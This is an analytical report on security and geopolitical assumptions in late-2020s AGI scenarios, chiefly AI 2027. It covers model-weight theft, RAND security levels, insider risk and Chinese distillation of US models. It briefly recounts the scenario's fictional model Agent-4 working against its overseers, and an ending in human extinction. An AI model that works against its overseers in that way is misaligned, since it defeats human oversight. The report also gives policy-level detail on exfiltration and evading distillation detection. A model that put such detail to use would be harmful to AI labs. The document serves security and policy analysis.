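# Security and geopolitical assumptions in late-2020s AGI scenarios

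## What the scenarios claim and which claims can now be checked

Since 2024 several forecasters have published detailed scenarios in which artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do nearly all cognitive work at least as well as skilled people, arrives in the late 2020s while the United States and China compete to build it. Each scenario is a dated story rather than a probability for a single event. Much of the story concerns security and geopolitics, and the outcome depends on whether China can steal American models, how much computing power each country has, how far governments take over AI companies, and whether anyone can slow down without falling too far behind.

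One of the two best-known texts is "Situational Awareness", an essay series that the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner published in June 2024. *Situational awareness a two year scorecard*, a 2026 review on the Effective Altruism Forum, lists the essays' main dated claims. Models would do the work of an AI researcher by 2027, and the US government would launch a formal AGI project by 2027 or 2028. An "intelligence explosion", in which AI speeds up AI research, producing still better AI, would follow between 2027 and 2029. Superintelligence, AI much better than the best humans at every cognitive task, would bring a decisive advantage in the 2030s.

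The other is AI Futures Project's *AI 2027*, from April 2025, which tells its forecast as a story with dates and numbers, giving critics specific claims to dispute. The project is a non-profit led by Daniel Kokotajlo, who worked on governance at OpenAI. He wrote the content with Eli Lifland, Thomas Larsen and Romeo Dean, and the blogger Scott Alexander rewrote it to make it more readable. They drafted one period at a time until they reached an ending, then scrapped the draft and started again. They drew on about 25 tabletop exercises, which are games that simulate AGI development, and on feedback from over 100 people. In the AXRP podcast episode *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, Lifland said they wrote it because many people said that some sort of AI takeover might happen, but hardly anyone had worked through what it would look like.

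According to AI Futures Project's *About Us* page, the exercises begin in April 2027, when an American company has just built a superhuman coder and China has already stolen the model. Players' choices can therefore inform a forecast of what follows a theft, but they are not evidence that a theft will happen.

In July 2026 the same team published *AI 2040* (Kokotajlo, Larsen and colleagues, 2026), a scenario describing how the US and Chinese governments could delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. They offer it as a recommendation, so its events should not be scored as predictions.

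### Basic terms

A rival might want to steal the model weights and algorithmic secrets of a frontier lab, a company that trains the most capable AI models of its time. The weights are the file of learned numbers that makes up a trained model, and anyone with the file and enough chips can run the model without repeating the training. In AI 2027 the file is several terabytes, so a lab can make theft harder by closing its data centres' fastest outside connections. Algorithmic secrets are unpublished knowledge of how to train better models. Closing connections does not protect many of these secrets, because they are simple enough to pass on in conversation.

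AI labs need compute, the computing power of AI chips, to train models, run experiments and run copies of the finished models. US export controls restrict the sale of advanced chips and chipmaking tools abroad. In AI 2027, these controls and a lack of government support leave China with about 12 per cent of the world's AI compute in mid-2026.

The pace of the story depends on a quantity called the progress multiplier. If a lab gets as much algorithmic research done in one week with AI as it would in *m* weeks without it, its multiplier is *m*. The leading lab in the story reaches 1.5 in early 2026. The multiplier accounts for the time experiments take to run, so a model that writes code thirty times faster than a person raises the multiplier much less than thirtyfold. It excludes the gains from adding more chips, which the AI Futures Project credits with about half of AI progress. As long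 as compute grows at its usual rate, overall progress runs at roughly (*m* + 1)/2 times its normal speed, or about 5.5 times when *m* is 10.

The multiplier is also a relative speed, and researchers can run out of things to discover. Suppose the cost of training a model of fixed ability halves every year, and human researchers would hit diminishing returns after five to ten years. A multiplier of 100 would shorten each halving to 3.65 days, but diminishing returns would set in after 18 to 37 days.

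This multiplier makes a lag between the two countries' best models matter more. In August 2027 the leading American lab has a multiplier of 25, so two months of its work amount to about four years of ordinary algorithmic research. The officials in the story therefore see a delay that would hardly matter commercially in 2025 as a possible gap in military power.

### The plot of AI 2027

The story follows two fictional companies, OpenBrain in the United States and DeepCent in China, which is about six months behind and short of chips. In mid-2026 China's leader, until then suspicious of software companies, commits the state to AGI. He starts to merge Chinese AI research into a collective around DeepCent and creates the Centralized Development Zone (CDZ), a secured site for its chips and researchers. OpenBrain meanwhile uses each model to speed up work on the next. Its unreleased Agent-2 triples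 the pace of its algorithmic research in January 2027, and in February Chinese intelligence steals the model's weights. The US president authorises cyberattacks on DeepCent, which do little damage, and the White House adds military and intelligence staff to OpenBrain's security team. Both countries reposition forces around Taiwan. Through the spring and summer AI takes over most of OpenBrain's research while the government increases its control, requiring security clearances for staff in May and wiretapping employees by August. Officials also draft plans to give rival companies' data centres to OpenBrain and to attack Chinese data centres. China, now two months behind, sounds out American diplomats on arms control without success. In September OpenBrain's safety researchers find signs that their newest model, Agent-4, is working against them, and in October a whistleblower leaks their memo.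 A new committee of company and government representatives must then choose between slowing down and continuing to race. The story has an ending for each choice. Humanity goes extinct if the committee chooses to race, and a small American committee holds the power if it chooses to slow down.

### Judging a detailed story

A forecast with this many parts is almost certain to be wrong somewhere. If a scenario has ten steps, and each has an 80 per cent chance of happening once the earlier ones have, all ten have about an 11 per cent chance of happening. A reader who finds the whole scenario improbable has therefore learned little about any one step. Likewise, an accurate figure for Chinese compute is no reason to believe that a theft will happen.

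Writing down the most likely event for every month would also have made the scenario unrealistic, because it would have left out unlikely shocks. Lifland gave AXRP the example of a drastic event with a 3 per cent chance each month. A writer who always picks the most likely outcome will never include it, yet the chance that it happens at least once in the 30 months from publication to October 2027 is about 60 per cent. Lifland thought in hindsight that the team had perhaps included too few shocks.

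He also said that on the large questions (timing, whether AI systems become misaligned, how far governments get involved) the team tried to write what it thought most likely, then filled in details it knew to be improbable. The team gave the exact goals of the AI systems in the story, for instance, a probability of perhaps 10 or 20 per cent. By this standard, it should not count against AI 2027 if China builds its largest AI site somewhere other than the Tianwan nuclear plant, where the scenario puts the CDZ, but it should count heavily if China does not centralise its AI effort at all.

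The authors considered 2027 the most likely single year for AGI, but their medians, the dates by which each thought AGI as likely as not, ranged from 2028 to 2035. Scott Alexander, in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, suggested reading the scenario as "an 80th percentile fast scenario". The authors called their forecast through 2026 much better grounded than the rest, because it could extend existing trends, and they thought progress during 2027 might be up to about five times slower or faster than they wrote. The AI Futures Project also described April 2027, the opening of the exercise, as the last period that felt close to a robust prediction. Most of the geopolitical plot consists of what the two governments do after that, which is outside the part the authors were confident in.

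They also hoped the events would not happen, and said they were not recommending anything, including the slowdown ending, which they wrote as the most likely way for humans to stay in control from a bad starting point.

### What has fallen due

As of December 2026, the dates in roughly the first third of the geopolitical story have passed, so those claims can now be checked. The table lists the main claims by date, with the conditions each one depends on.

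| Claim in AI 2027 | Date in the story | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|
| DeepCent trails by about six months | Mid-2026 | Existing trends |
| China has about 12% of the world's AI compute | Mid-2026 | Chip production, smuggling, export controls |
| China begins to merge its AI projects and builds the CDZ | Mid-2026 | A political decision in Beijing |
| The leading US lab can keep out top criminal hackers and insiders | Mid-2026 | The lab's own priorities |
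| The Pentagon quietly expands direct contracts with the leading lab | Late 2026 | Procurement decisions |
| China steals a frontier model's weights | February 2027 | A model worth the risk, and weak security |
| Military and intelligence staff join the lab's security team | February 2027 | The theft |
| Officials plan to transfer rivals' data centres to one company | August 2027 | Very fast automated research |
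| A joint committee of company and government oversees the lab | October 2027 | Very fast research, signs of misalignment, a leak |

Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) graded their own mid-2026 claims in August, in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*. They judged the six-month lag about right, since a composite of many benchmarks put the gap at about seven months. They still found 12 per cent a reasonable figure for Chinese compute, but admitted they were unsure of the true number. They doubted that leading labs had reached the security level in the story, because Anthropic and OpenAI were not yet secure against current AI agents, though they allowed that protection of the weights alone might be better. They marked the chapter "China Wakes Up" as a miss because, although they say they are not China specialists, they thought they would have heard of a merger of the country's AI projects. Nardo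 (2026) agreed on 1 December, in *Forecasting alpha is running out*, writing that DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai still compete independently.

The claims that did well here mostly extend existing trends, and the clear failure is a prediction about a political choice. Nardo sees the same split in Kokotajlo's 2021 forecast, "What 2026 Looks Like", where the technical predictions held up and most of the political and cultural ones did not. At least one political prediction was an exception. Astral Codex Ten notes that the forecast included American restrictions on chip exports to China, though it expected them in mid-2024 and they came in late 2022.

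Chinese leaders in AI 2027 react to advances in AI, so if the advances come late, the reaction could reasonably come late too. The AI Futures Project's first review, *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), put real progress at roughly 65 per cent of the scenario's pace, and the August update raised that to between 70 and 90 per cent. At the August rates, an event that the scenario places in July 2026 would happen between late August 2026 and January 2027, so little of the extra time remains.

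METR, a research organisation that measures AI capabilities, recently estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as its historical rate (plausibly 1.3 to 3 times), and guessed that AI accounted for about 80 per cent of the acceleration. From this, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that by November AI was speeding up overall progress by a factor of 1.7, five months ahead of the schedule in AI 2027. Their most aggressive model had put the chance of such a speed-up by that month at less than 4 per cent. On this measure, the condition for a Chinese awakening was met early, but the centralisation still has not happened.

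The same estimate matters more for the claims set in 2027, because most of them are conditional on fast progress. Everyone who wrote the November update now expects a superhuman AI researcher during 2027, unless there is a substantial deliberate slowdown. They roughly mean that a company would sooner lose all its human researchers than its AI ones. Their forecasts had moved later before moving earlier again. Early in 2026, Lifland told AXRP that Kokotajlo's median date for AGI was about 2030. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) surveys reactions and reports that many people remain unconvinced. But people who expected fast progress have recently been more accurate. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored 18 months of forecasts and found that superforecasters, who have the best record on geopolitical events, had underestimated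 AI progress the most.

Fast progress would make the conditional claims testable but would not by itself confirm them. If a superhuman AI researcher existed in 2027, observers could see whether Washington takes control of a lab under that pressure and whether Beijing tries to steal the model. In August, Lifland and colleagues made explicit that their dates assume AI development goes as fast as is technically feasible, with no government intervention to slow it. If governments or companies deliberately slow AI development, the dates in the later chapters of AI 2027 will pass without a test of the claims.

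## The forecast theft of model weights

The chance of a theft like the one in AI 2027 depends on how capable the thieves are and how well the lab protects itself. AI 2027 rates both on a scale from RAND, an American non-profit that researches public policy.

### RAND's scale of attackers and defences

The scale comes from RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), which sorts attacks into five classes, OC1 to OC5 (for "operational capacity"), by the resources behind them. The security levels SL1 to SL5 describe the protection a lab needs against the class with the same number.

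| Class | Typical attackers | People | Time | Budget, up to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | Amateurs, untargeted attacks | One, with limited experience | Several days | $1,000 |
| OC2 | Professional hackers trying their luck | One capable professional | Several weeks | $10,000 |
| OC3 | Major criminal groups, industrial spies, insiders | Ten professionals, or one insider | Several months | $1 million |
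| OC4 | Leading intelligence agencies, in ordinary operations | 100 specialists | A year | $10 million |
| OC5 | The most capable states, in top-priority operations | 1,000 specialists | Several years | $1 billion |

The step from OC3 to OC4 is larger than the difference in budgets, because state attackers also have legal cover, access to communications networks, and infrastructure that took years to build. Leading cyber powers can run more than 100 OC4 operations a year, while OC5 covers only the handful that are a state's highest priorities. RAND also claims less for the higher security levels. It says an SL3 system "can likely thwart" criminal groups and insiders, but an SL5 system only "could plausibly be claimed to thwart" most top-priority state operations.

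RAND's researchers interviewed 32 experts, 14 of them senior staff at frontier labs. They listed 38 ways to steal weights, ranging from software flaws to bribery and armed break-ins, and used the experts' judgements to score how feasible each one was for each class of attacker. Eight of the 38 were probably infeasible for OC1 to OC3 but feasible for states. The experts agreed much less about state attackers than about criminals. Many of the national security specialists said that the vast majority of the major state attacks they knew of had never become public, so a count of known incidents would understate the danger.

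An SL2 lab keeps its weights only on servers, never on laptops. At SL3 it also gives fewer people access, makes them work through software that hinders copying, and has two independent layers of security. SL4 adds hardware limits on how fast data can leave and raises the number of layers to four. SL5 requires eight layers and, except for models in production use, a network with no connection to the outside world. In 2024 RAND judged SL5 "currently not possible" and thought labs would probably need help from the national security agencies to reach it. Some of its experts believed the SL3 measures would stop any attacker, while others thought no system would seriously hinder an OC5 operation.

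### How AI 2027 applies the scale

In *Security Forecast*, a supplement to AI 2027, Dean (2025) split RAND's levels into one scale for weights and another for algorithmic secrets. A lab is at level 3 for weights if it has a 95 per cent chance of defeating an OC3 attempt to steal a frontier model in under two months. It is at level 3 for secrets if it has the same chance of stopping an OC3 attacker from taking more than 1 KB of the most useful 10 KB of information from the past month. The other levels follow the same pattern.

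These definitions are more exact than RAND's, but they describe a single attempt. A lab that only just meets the standard has about a 40 per cent chance (1 − 0.95¹⁰) of losing its weights if it faces ten independent attempts.

Dean expected the model file to reach 10 TB (terabytes) in April 2027. To copy it within the two-month limit, a thief would have to move 5 TB a month, or about 2 MB a second, which many home broadband lines can carry. Closing a data centre's fastest connections prevents a theft that takes hours, but the lab must also detect or block a much slower transfer that lasts for weeks.

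Dean's forecast for the leading lab in each country was as follows.

| | Dec 2024 | Dec 2025 | Dec 2026 | Apr 2027 | Aug 2027 | Dec 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenBrain, weights level | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| OpenBrain, secrets level | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 5 |
| DeepCent, weights level | 0 | 1 | 3 | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| OpenBrain staff with access to key secrets | 1,000 | 1,500 | 2,000 | 300 | 200 | 100 |
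| Of these, people leaking to China | 5 | 10 | 20 | 3 | 1 | 0 |

He started OpenBrain at level 2 because he assumed that about 1,000 employees at labs such as OpenAI and Anthropic worked with model weights every day, which left the labs vulnerable to insiders. Google, an older and larger company, might already have been at level 3. He saw little reason for any lab to improve its security in 2025, when open-weight models, which anyone can download, were close to the frontier. He expected that in 2026 the models would begin to speed up AI research noticeably, and a six-month lead over China would become worth protecting.

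In Dean's forecast, the US government joins the effort after the theft, and going from level 3 to level 5 takes about twelve months. China reaches level 5 a few months earlier because it fears American sabotage and has gathered its work at one site. His forecast for secrets is less consistent, since OpenBrain reaches level 5 in December 2027 in the table but in 2028 in the text.

### Why secrets are harder to protect

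Dean compared the amounts of data a thief has to move each month, 1 KB for secrets and 2 TB for weights, and described the first as around a million times smaller. It is about two billion times smaller (10³ bytes against 2 × 10¹²), so the error understates his case. One kilobyte is roughly 160 words of English, which an employee could memorise.

A lab also cannot keep its secrets in one place. Dean estimated that around 1,000 employees had broad access to the secrets and could probably reproduce them from memory for a foreign government or, if they changed jobs, for a rival company. He thought an amateur might obtain something important by bribing an office cleaner with $5,000.

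A second RAND team later reached a similar view in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore et al., 2026). The 20 experts it drew on ranked human sources as the greatest threat, including employees who talk carelessly at conferences or parties. Even the most valuable ideas can be easy to steal. The attention mechanism, the central idea in today's language models, is compact enough to leak in an overheard phone call. The report's main remedy is to divide the research so that few people know all of it, which slows the work because researchers often need to combine ideas from several areas. The strictest security level also calls for government-style vetting, travel restrictions and living quarters on site.

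Brass-Gershovich and colleagues also compared the gains from stealing weights with those from stealing ideas. Stolen weights give the thief a working model at once. A stolen idea can improve every model the thief trains afterwards, but only if the thief has the chips, data and engineers to use it.

Dean first estimated that 0.5 per cent of employees were spies, a rate he considered roughly consistent with the Manhattan Project's thousand most important employees. At that rate, the chance that 1,000 people include no spy is 0.995¹⁰⁰⁰, or less than 1 per cent. He raised the rate to 1 per cent for 2026, when governments would be paying more attention. In 2027 AI takes over much of the research, so OpenBrain can restrict access to a small group. The last spy loses access before December.

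That last step is hard to reconcile with one of Dean's own polls. He asked ten people how likely it was that 200 top researchers on a US government project would include at least one spy or coerced person, even if the project selected its staff to avoid this. They put the chance at 51 per cent, and at about 32 per cent for a Chinese project. If each researcher carries the same independent risk, the US estimate implies about 0.36 per cent per person, and a group of 100 would still have a 30 per cent chance of including someone compromised. Dean thought that a single such person would make level 5 for secrets almost impossible, and level 5 allows only a 5 per cent chance of failure. On these assumptions, the project would have to shrink to about 14 people to meet that limit. He expected superhuman AI surveillance to solve much of the problem, so his forecast for secrets depends on the same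 rapid AI progress as the rest of the story.

### Why China waits, and why it may get one chance

Algorithmic secrets are easier to steal than model weights, so China needs a strong reason to attempt the weight theft. In the AI Futures Project's story, Chinese intelligence has taken algorithmic secrets from OpenBrain for years, and sometimes code. China is still falling behind in mid-2026 because its weaker models speed up research less than OpenBrain's do. Stealing the weights would give DeepCent the use of OpenBrain's models for its own research.

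Chinese officials believe they can steal the weights, but perhaps only once, since OpenBrain would detect the theft and tighten its security. They can take Agent-1 immediately or wait for a better model and risk the lab's defences becoming too strong. In the scenario, Agent-1 makes algorithmic research about 50 per cent faster, while Agent-2 makes it 200 per cent faster. Because the second gain is about four times as large, waiting is better if the later attempt has more than a quarter of the earlier one's chance of success. This calculation leaves out the months in which China could have been using Agent-1.

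The imagined operation relies on an employee with legitimate access to the servers, who might be a willing spy, a victim of coercion or someone unaware that hackers are using their account. Copying the weights takes less than two hours. An AI system that monitors OpenBrain's network traffic detects the theft, and the company then tells the White House.

China does most of the work before the theft, when it places or recruits the people it will need. Russia also tries to steal Agent-2 but fails because it waited too long and had not infiltrated the right places. Years of preparation therefore matter more to this theft than the budgets in RAND's table. A lab that can keep out well-funded hackers is still exposed if one of its administrators works for them.

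### What the polls support

Dean based several of his estimates on two anonymous polls of people at AI security events. The larger poll took place on 16 November 2024 at a workshop in Berkeley run by FAR.Labs, a research workspace for AI safety, and 27 of the 30 participants answered.

| Statement | Agree | Neutral | Disagree |
|---|---|---|---|
| A state will most likely steal frontier weights from a US company before 2030 | 21 | 4 | 2 |
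| No company will achieve SL5 for its weights unless the law requires or strongly encourages it and the government helps | 17 | 5 | 5 |
| With AI security as its top defence priority and over $100 billion, the government could bring an entire frontier project to SL5 in under six months | 6 | 6 | 15 |

The 27 were not a random sample of security specialists. They attended a workshop on AI security, so they probably worry about it more than most of their colleagues do. Even with a random sample, the share of all specialists who agree with the first statement could be anywhere from about 59 to 89 per cent.

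The first statement is also much broader than the event in the scenario, since it covers theft by any state from any US company at any date before 2030. Suppose someone at the workshop put the chance of such a theft at 60 per cent and spread the risk evenly over the period. That person would put the chance of a theft by the end of February 2027 at only about one in three. The chance of China stealing from the leading lab by then would be lower still. The poll is reasonable evidence that specialists considered the labs' defences weak against states, but it gives little support for the scenario's date.

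The second poll took place on 23 January 2025 at an online forecasting session, also run by FAR.Labs, with ten people. Besides the question about spies, it included questions about how quickly the US government would respond to a theft. The group gave a 47 per cent chance that the government would learn of a 2027 theft within a month. They gave a 33 per cent chance that, if it learned China had stolen a model with strong hacking skills, it would urgently raise security to SL5 within six months. They gave a 42 per cent chance that Stargate, OpenAI's planned data-centre project, or a cluster of similar size would meet SL5 before 2028.

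Dean then assumed detection within four weeks and level 5 security for weights by the end of 2027. He reasonably adjusted the probabilities upwards because AI advances faster in the scenario than the participants were likely to expect, and the government is more involved. Even so, the story includes two outcomes that this small group thought less likely than not, and both make a second theft harder.

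The question about law and state help has since received more attention. RAND later studied the nuclear, chemical and health-care industries for a report on how to enforce security standards at AI companies. It concluded that requirements alone are not enough and someone must also be able to verify compliance and punish violations.

### Would there be only one theft?

OpenBrain trains two more important models, Agent-3 and Agent-4, before the security of its weights reaches level 5, but in the story China steals neither. OpenBrain closes many of its data centres' fast connections, so copying Agent-3's 10 TB would take more than three months, and American intelligence is watching for preparations. China also has less to gain, since it is only about two months behind and a second operation would take a long time to prepare.

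All of this assumes that OpenBrain notices the first theft. The ten forecasters gave the government only about an even chance of hearing of it within a month. If they are right, there is a substantial chance that security stays as it was and China can repeat the operation with the next model. File size could also become less of an obstacle. Dean expected the file to shrink from 10 TB in April 2027 to 5 TB in December as training became more efficient. A thief might also get much of a model's value from a compressed copy, or by distillation (training another model on its outputs).

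A second theft would matter more to the plot than the first. The committee that decides in October whether to slow down has a lead of about two months, and the theft of Agent-4 would remove most of it.

### Would China bother?

Max Harms doubts that even the first theft would happen on schedule. He works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that studies the risk of human extinction from AI, and wrote its *Thoughts on AI 2027*. Harms expects security to be worse than in the scenario, with several spies in every major Western lab in 2027, but he does not think China will have used up "a bunch of intelligence capacity" on Agent-2's weights by February. He thinks China's leaders are content to follow closely behind and will happily use spies to steal algorithmic improvements. He also thinks a thief would have little reason to take Agent-1, because a company such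 as Meta would publish a comparable model within months.

Weak security therefore makes a theft both easier and less necessary. If ideas leak freely and rival labs are less than two months behind the leader, as Harms also expects, China gains only a little time from an operation that could expose its best agents. In the scenario, even a little time becomes valuable once AI does most of the research. This explains the theft only if Chinese leaders already believe it in early 2027, but Harms expects Xi Jinping to be thinking about keeping pace rather than about superintelligence.

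He added that the theft hardly matters to the story, because American intelligence might detect China nationalising its AI labs and react in much the same way. In August 2026, however, the AI 2027 team marked its forecast of that nationalisation as a miss.

### Are stolen weights useful without compute?

China is short of chips in the scenario, but how much this limits its use of a stolen model depends on what it wants the model for. A state that wanted one for hacking would need few chips. RAND noted that a thief avoids the cost of training, which reports put at $78 million for GPT-4, and needs only the model's design and enough chips to run it. In 2024 RAND estimated the running cost at less than half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is a short piece of text, often part of a word).

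A state that wants to automate AI research has to run thousands of copies and test their ideas, and in the story DeepCent struggles to run Agent-2 efficiently. Dean estimates the progress multiplier, the factor by which AI speeds up algorithmic research, at 2 for OpenBrain and 1.5 for DeepCent in December 2026. In April 2027, two months after the theft, the multipliers are 5 and 4, and by August they are 25 and 10. The gap widens partly because OpenBrain keeps training Agent-2 and updates its weights every day, so China's copy is out of date almost immediately. OpenBrain later has Agent-3 and Agent-4 as well. On these figures, the theft brings China close to the frontier for a few months, and staying there would take more chips or another theft.

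### How secure the labs are in 2026

Dean's forecast of security level 3 (SL3) for weights in December 2026 is near the top of most outside estimates. *Closing the AI Security Gap*, a 2026 analysis, places frontier companies broadly at SL3, which is not enough against nation-states. In her talk *Security*, Lisa Thiergart, who works on security standards for AI data centres, estimated that most labs were finishing SL2 and moving to SL3, and that perhaps a few were starting on SL4. *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights* gives a range of SL2 to SL3. These estimates are judgements because, as Thiergart pointed out, the labs do not publish their RAND levels.

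The labs' policies do not commit them to full protection against states. Google DeepMind's 2025 framework recommended security between SL2 and SL4, depending on how dangerous a model was. Anthropic's 2025 standard for its more dangerous models was meant to stop most attackers, but it excluded state programmes that target the company specifically. It also excluded insiders who can request access to systems that handle the weights, although RAND's SL3 covers insiders. Anthropic could therefore meet its own standard and still be vulnerable to the kind of theft AI 2027 describes.

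Anthropic had also tied its future models to higher security. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the company had committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next capability level. It replaced that policy on 24 February 2026. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the company wrote that it might be unable to achieve the higher levels alone, and cited RAND's judgement on protection from states. It now lists what it will do itself separately from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The change fits the view of the 17 workshop participants who thought companies would not reach SL5 without law and government help.

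RAND's scale may also overstate the labs' security, because it measures attackers in human specialists. Dean kept RAND's attacker classes while forecasting that by August 2027 OpenBrain's AI could do as much hacking in a working day as a top team of 250 people. A criminal gang with a model like that would no longer be an OC3 attacker, and a lab built to withstand ten professionals might not withstand it. The AI 2027 team gave a similar reason in August 2026 for doubting that Anthropic and OpenAI had reached the security level in the story.

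SL5 now looks unlikely by December 2027. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) published a first set of requirements in the spring. Its web edition lists 43 controls and aims for 2028 or 2029. It starts with buildings, hardware and staff because these need years of planning. *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights* estimates that the research and development will take up to five years. AI can shorten the software work, perhaps greatly, but it cannot speed up construction or staff background checks as much. If SL5 arrives even a year later than in AI 2027, and AI progress keeps to the scenario's pace, the labs will train their first superintelligent models while a determined state could still steal them.

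## Distillation, espionage and breaches in 2025–2026

The best-documented losses from US labs in 2025 and 2026 were their models' answers, which the labs and the US government say Chinese companies collected in bulk and used to train their own models. Three security researchers gained access to OpenAI's internal code, and a jury convicted a former Google engineer of stealing documents about the company's AI hardware and software. None of these cases involved a state stealing frontier model weights.

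That is only weak evidence that no such theft has happened, because breaches can stay hidden for a long time. A hacker once entered OpenAI's internal messaging system and took details of its technology. The company told its staff in April 2023, but the public learned of it only in July 2024, when the *New York Times* reported it (Fortune, 2024). That hacker apparently had no link to a foreign government. An intelligence service would be more careful to avoid detection, which fits what RAND's specialists said about state attacks.

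The weight to give the lack of a public report depends on how likely a theft would be to become public. If someone thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that a state has already stolen frontier weights, and a 25 per cent chance that such a theft would be public by now, the lack of a report should lower the first estimate only to about 16 per cent. If the chance of disclosure were 75 per cent, the estimate would fall to about 6 per cent. The lack of a report also does not contradict AI 2027, because the theft in that scenario takes place in February 2027.

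### How distillation works

In distillation, a developer trains a weaker "student" model on the outputs of a stronger "teacher". The term originally had a narrower meaning, which Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* traces to a 2015 paper by Geoffrey Hinton and two colleagues, in which the student learns to match the teacher's probabilities. A language model gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next, then picks one. If the teacher gives "Paris" 70 per cent and "Lyon" 20 per cent, a student trained on both figures learns more than one trained only on the word "Paris". Customers of a commercial model usually see only the words, so distillation today mostly means training on text that a stronger model wrote.

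The developer writes prompts that cover the skill it wants, such as repairing software, sends them to the teacher and keeps the good answers. It then adjusts the student's weights to make each successive token of those answers more probable. If the answers include reasoning, the student learns to imitate that too. The teacher can also grade the student's own attempts, and the grades serve as rewards in reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error. DeepSeek used Claude as a grader, according to Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026).

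Distillation is also a normal part of the business. Labs distil their own large models into cheaper ones, and Google Cloud offers its customers tools for it. The dispute is about companies that distil a competitor's model without permission.

A student model learns the skills that the prompts cover but little about other subjects, and it does not acquire the teacher's weights, its design or the lab's training methods. Queries can reveal a small part of the weights. TweakTown's *Researchers break into OpenAI's and Google's AI models revealing hidden secrets* reported that in 2024 researchers recovered one layer of two older OpenAI models for under $20. Edouard Harris of Gladstone AI contrasted this with having the whole file: "If you have the weights, then you just have the full model." Safeguards may not carry over to the student. Anthropic thinks illicitly distilled models are unlikely to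 keep protections such as those that stop people using Claude to develop biological weapons.

| | Distillation | Stolen weights |
|---|---|---|
| Cost | Fees for the queries, plus the student's training | A covert operation, but no training |
| Completeness | An imperfect copy of selected skills | The whole model |
| Detectability | The lab handles every query but has to recognise the pattern | The lab may never notice |
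| Freshness | New data after each release, nothing from unreleased models | Fixed on the day of the theft, but can include unreleased models |
| Chips that run the US model | The lab's or its cloud provider's | The thief's |

For a country short of chips, distillation has an advantage over stealing a model's weights. When a Chinese company queries Claude, the model runs on someone else's hardware, whereas DeepCent in AI 2027 has to run the stolen Agent-2 on its own.

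### What the labs and US agencies allege

OpenAI began to complain privately soon after DeepSeek released its R1 model in early 2025. In a February 2026 memo to a House of Representatives committee, it accused DeepSeek of "ongoing efforts to free-ride" on American labs (Taipei Times, 2026). Google reported that it had disrupted attempts to copy its Gemini models, including one attempt that used more than 100,000 prompts (TechInformed, *Google disrupts Gemini model extraction attempts*). In April, policy analyst Yusuf Mahmood told the same House committee that xAI had made similar accusations.

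Anthropic has published the most detailed figures. In February it accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. In a 10 June letter to two senators, reported by The Standard, it accused operators affiliated with Alibaba of using almost 25,000 more between 22 April and 5 June.

| Company | Exchanges with Claude, according to Anthropic | Main targets |
|---|---|---|
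| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, marking of answers |
| Moonshot | Over 3.4 million | Tool use, coding, computer vision |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding, tool use |
| Alibaba | Over 28.8 million | Software engineering, reasoning, long tasks |

These figures are lower bounds for different periods. *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*, a report from the American think tank SCSP, warns that they are one company's allegations and have not been independently verified.

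The queries probably cost little. If the answers to Alibaba's queries averaged 1,000 tokens and cost $25 per million tokens, the whole campaign cost about $720,000, excluding the training of the student model. That is less than 1 per cent of the reported $78 million cost of training GPT-4, and well below the $10 million that RAND allows for an ordinary operation by a leading intelligence agency.

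The same campaign shows why a lab can find distillation hard to stop even though it handles every query. The 28.8 million exchanges were spread over 25,000 accounts and 45 days, which is about 26 per account per day, no more than a busy customer might send. The lab has to notice that thousands of ordinary-looking accounts are asking for the same things. Anthropic did notice, and wrote its letter five days after the period it described, but by then the operators had the answers. The campaign was about 1.7 times as large as the first three combined, and it came after Anthropic had publicised those three and described its new defences.

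The White House took up the labs' complaint in April. According to ASIS International, Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, wrote in a memo that foreign companies could use distillation to release products that seemed comparable on some benchmarks at a fraction of the cost.

In September the NSA, CISA and FBI (2026) went further in a joint advisory on distillation by Chinese companies. They accused DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of extracting billions of tokens from versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok since at least late 2024, "likely with Chinese government awareness". They also called DeepSeek's well-known $5.6 million training cost misleading because it leaves out the cost of the data obtained this way.

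In AI 2027, an intelligence service plans and carries out the theft. The agencies make the much weaker claim that companies broke other companies' terms of use to improve their own products, and that the Chinese government probably knew and did not stop them.

Some details of the advisory are inconsistent. The agencies write that DeepSeek distilled a list of US models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3, but the list includes GPT-5, released in August 2025, and Claude Sonnet 4.5, released that September. The original R1, released in January 2025, is older than about two thirds of the models on the list. DeepSeek later updated both R1 and V3, so the agencies may mean the updated versions, but then the dates are wrong. Several labs made the general accusation separately, so the error does not undermine it, but the advisory is a poor guide to which American model contributed to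 which Chinese one.

None of the three companies had responded when TechInformed covered the February accusations in *Anthropic accuses Chinese AI labs of Claude distillation*. Alibaba did not immediately respond to the June letter either. Martindale (2026) reports in *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* that Beijing warned of "countermeasures" if the United States tried to constrain Chinese models.

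### How much distillation explains

The agencies infer from the scale and sophistication of the campaigns that distillation is the core of the Chinese companies' strategy, "not merely a supplement". But the number of queries, though it shows how much a company wanted the data, is weak evidence of how much the data improved its models. DeepSeek, the most famous of the six, accounts for only about a third of 1 per cent of the exchanges Anthropic has counted. It may have relied more on OpenAI's models, as OpenAI's memo suggests.

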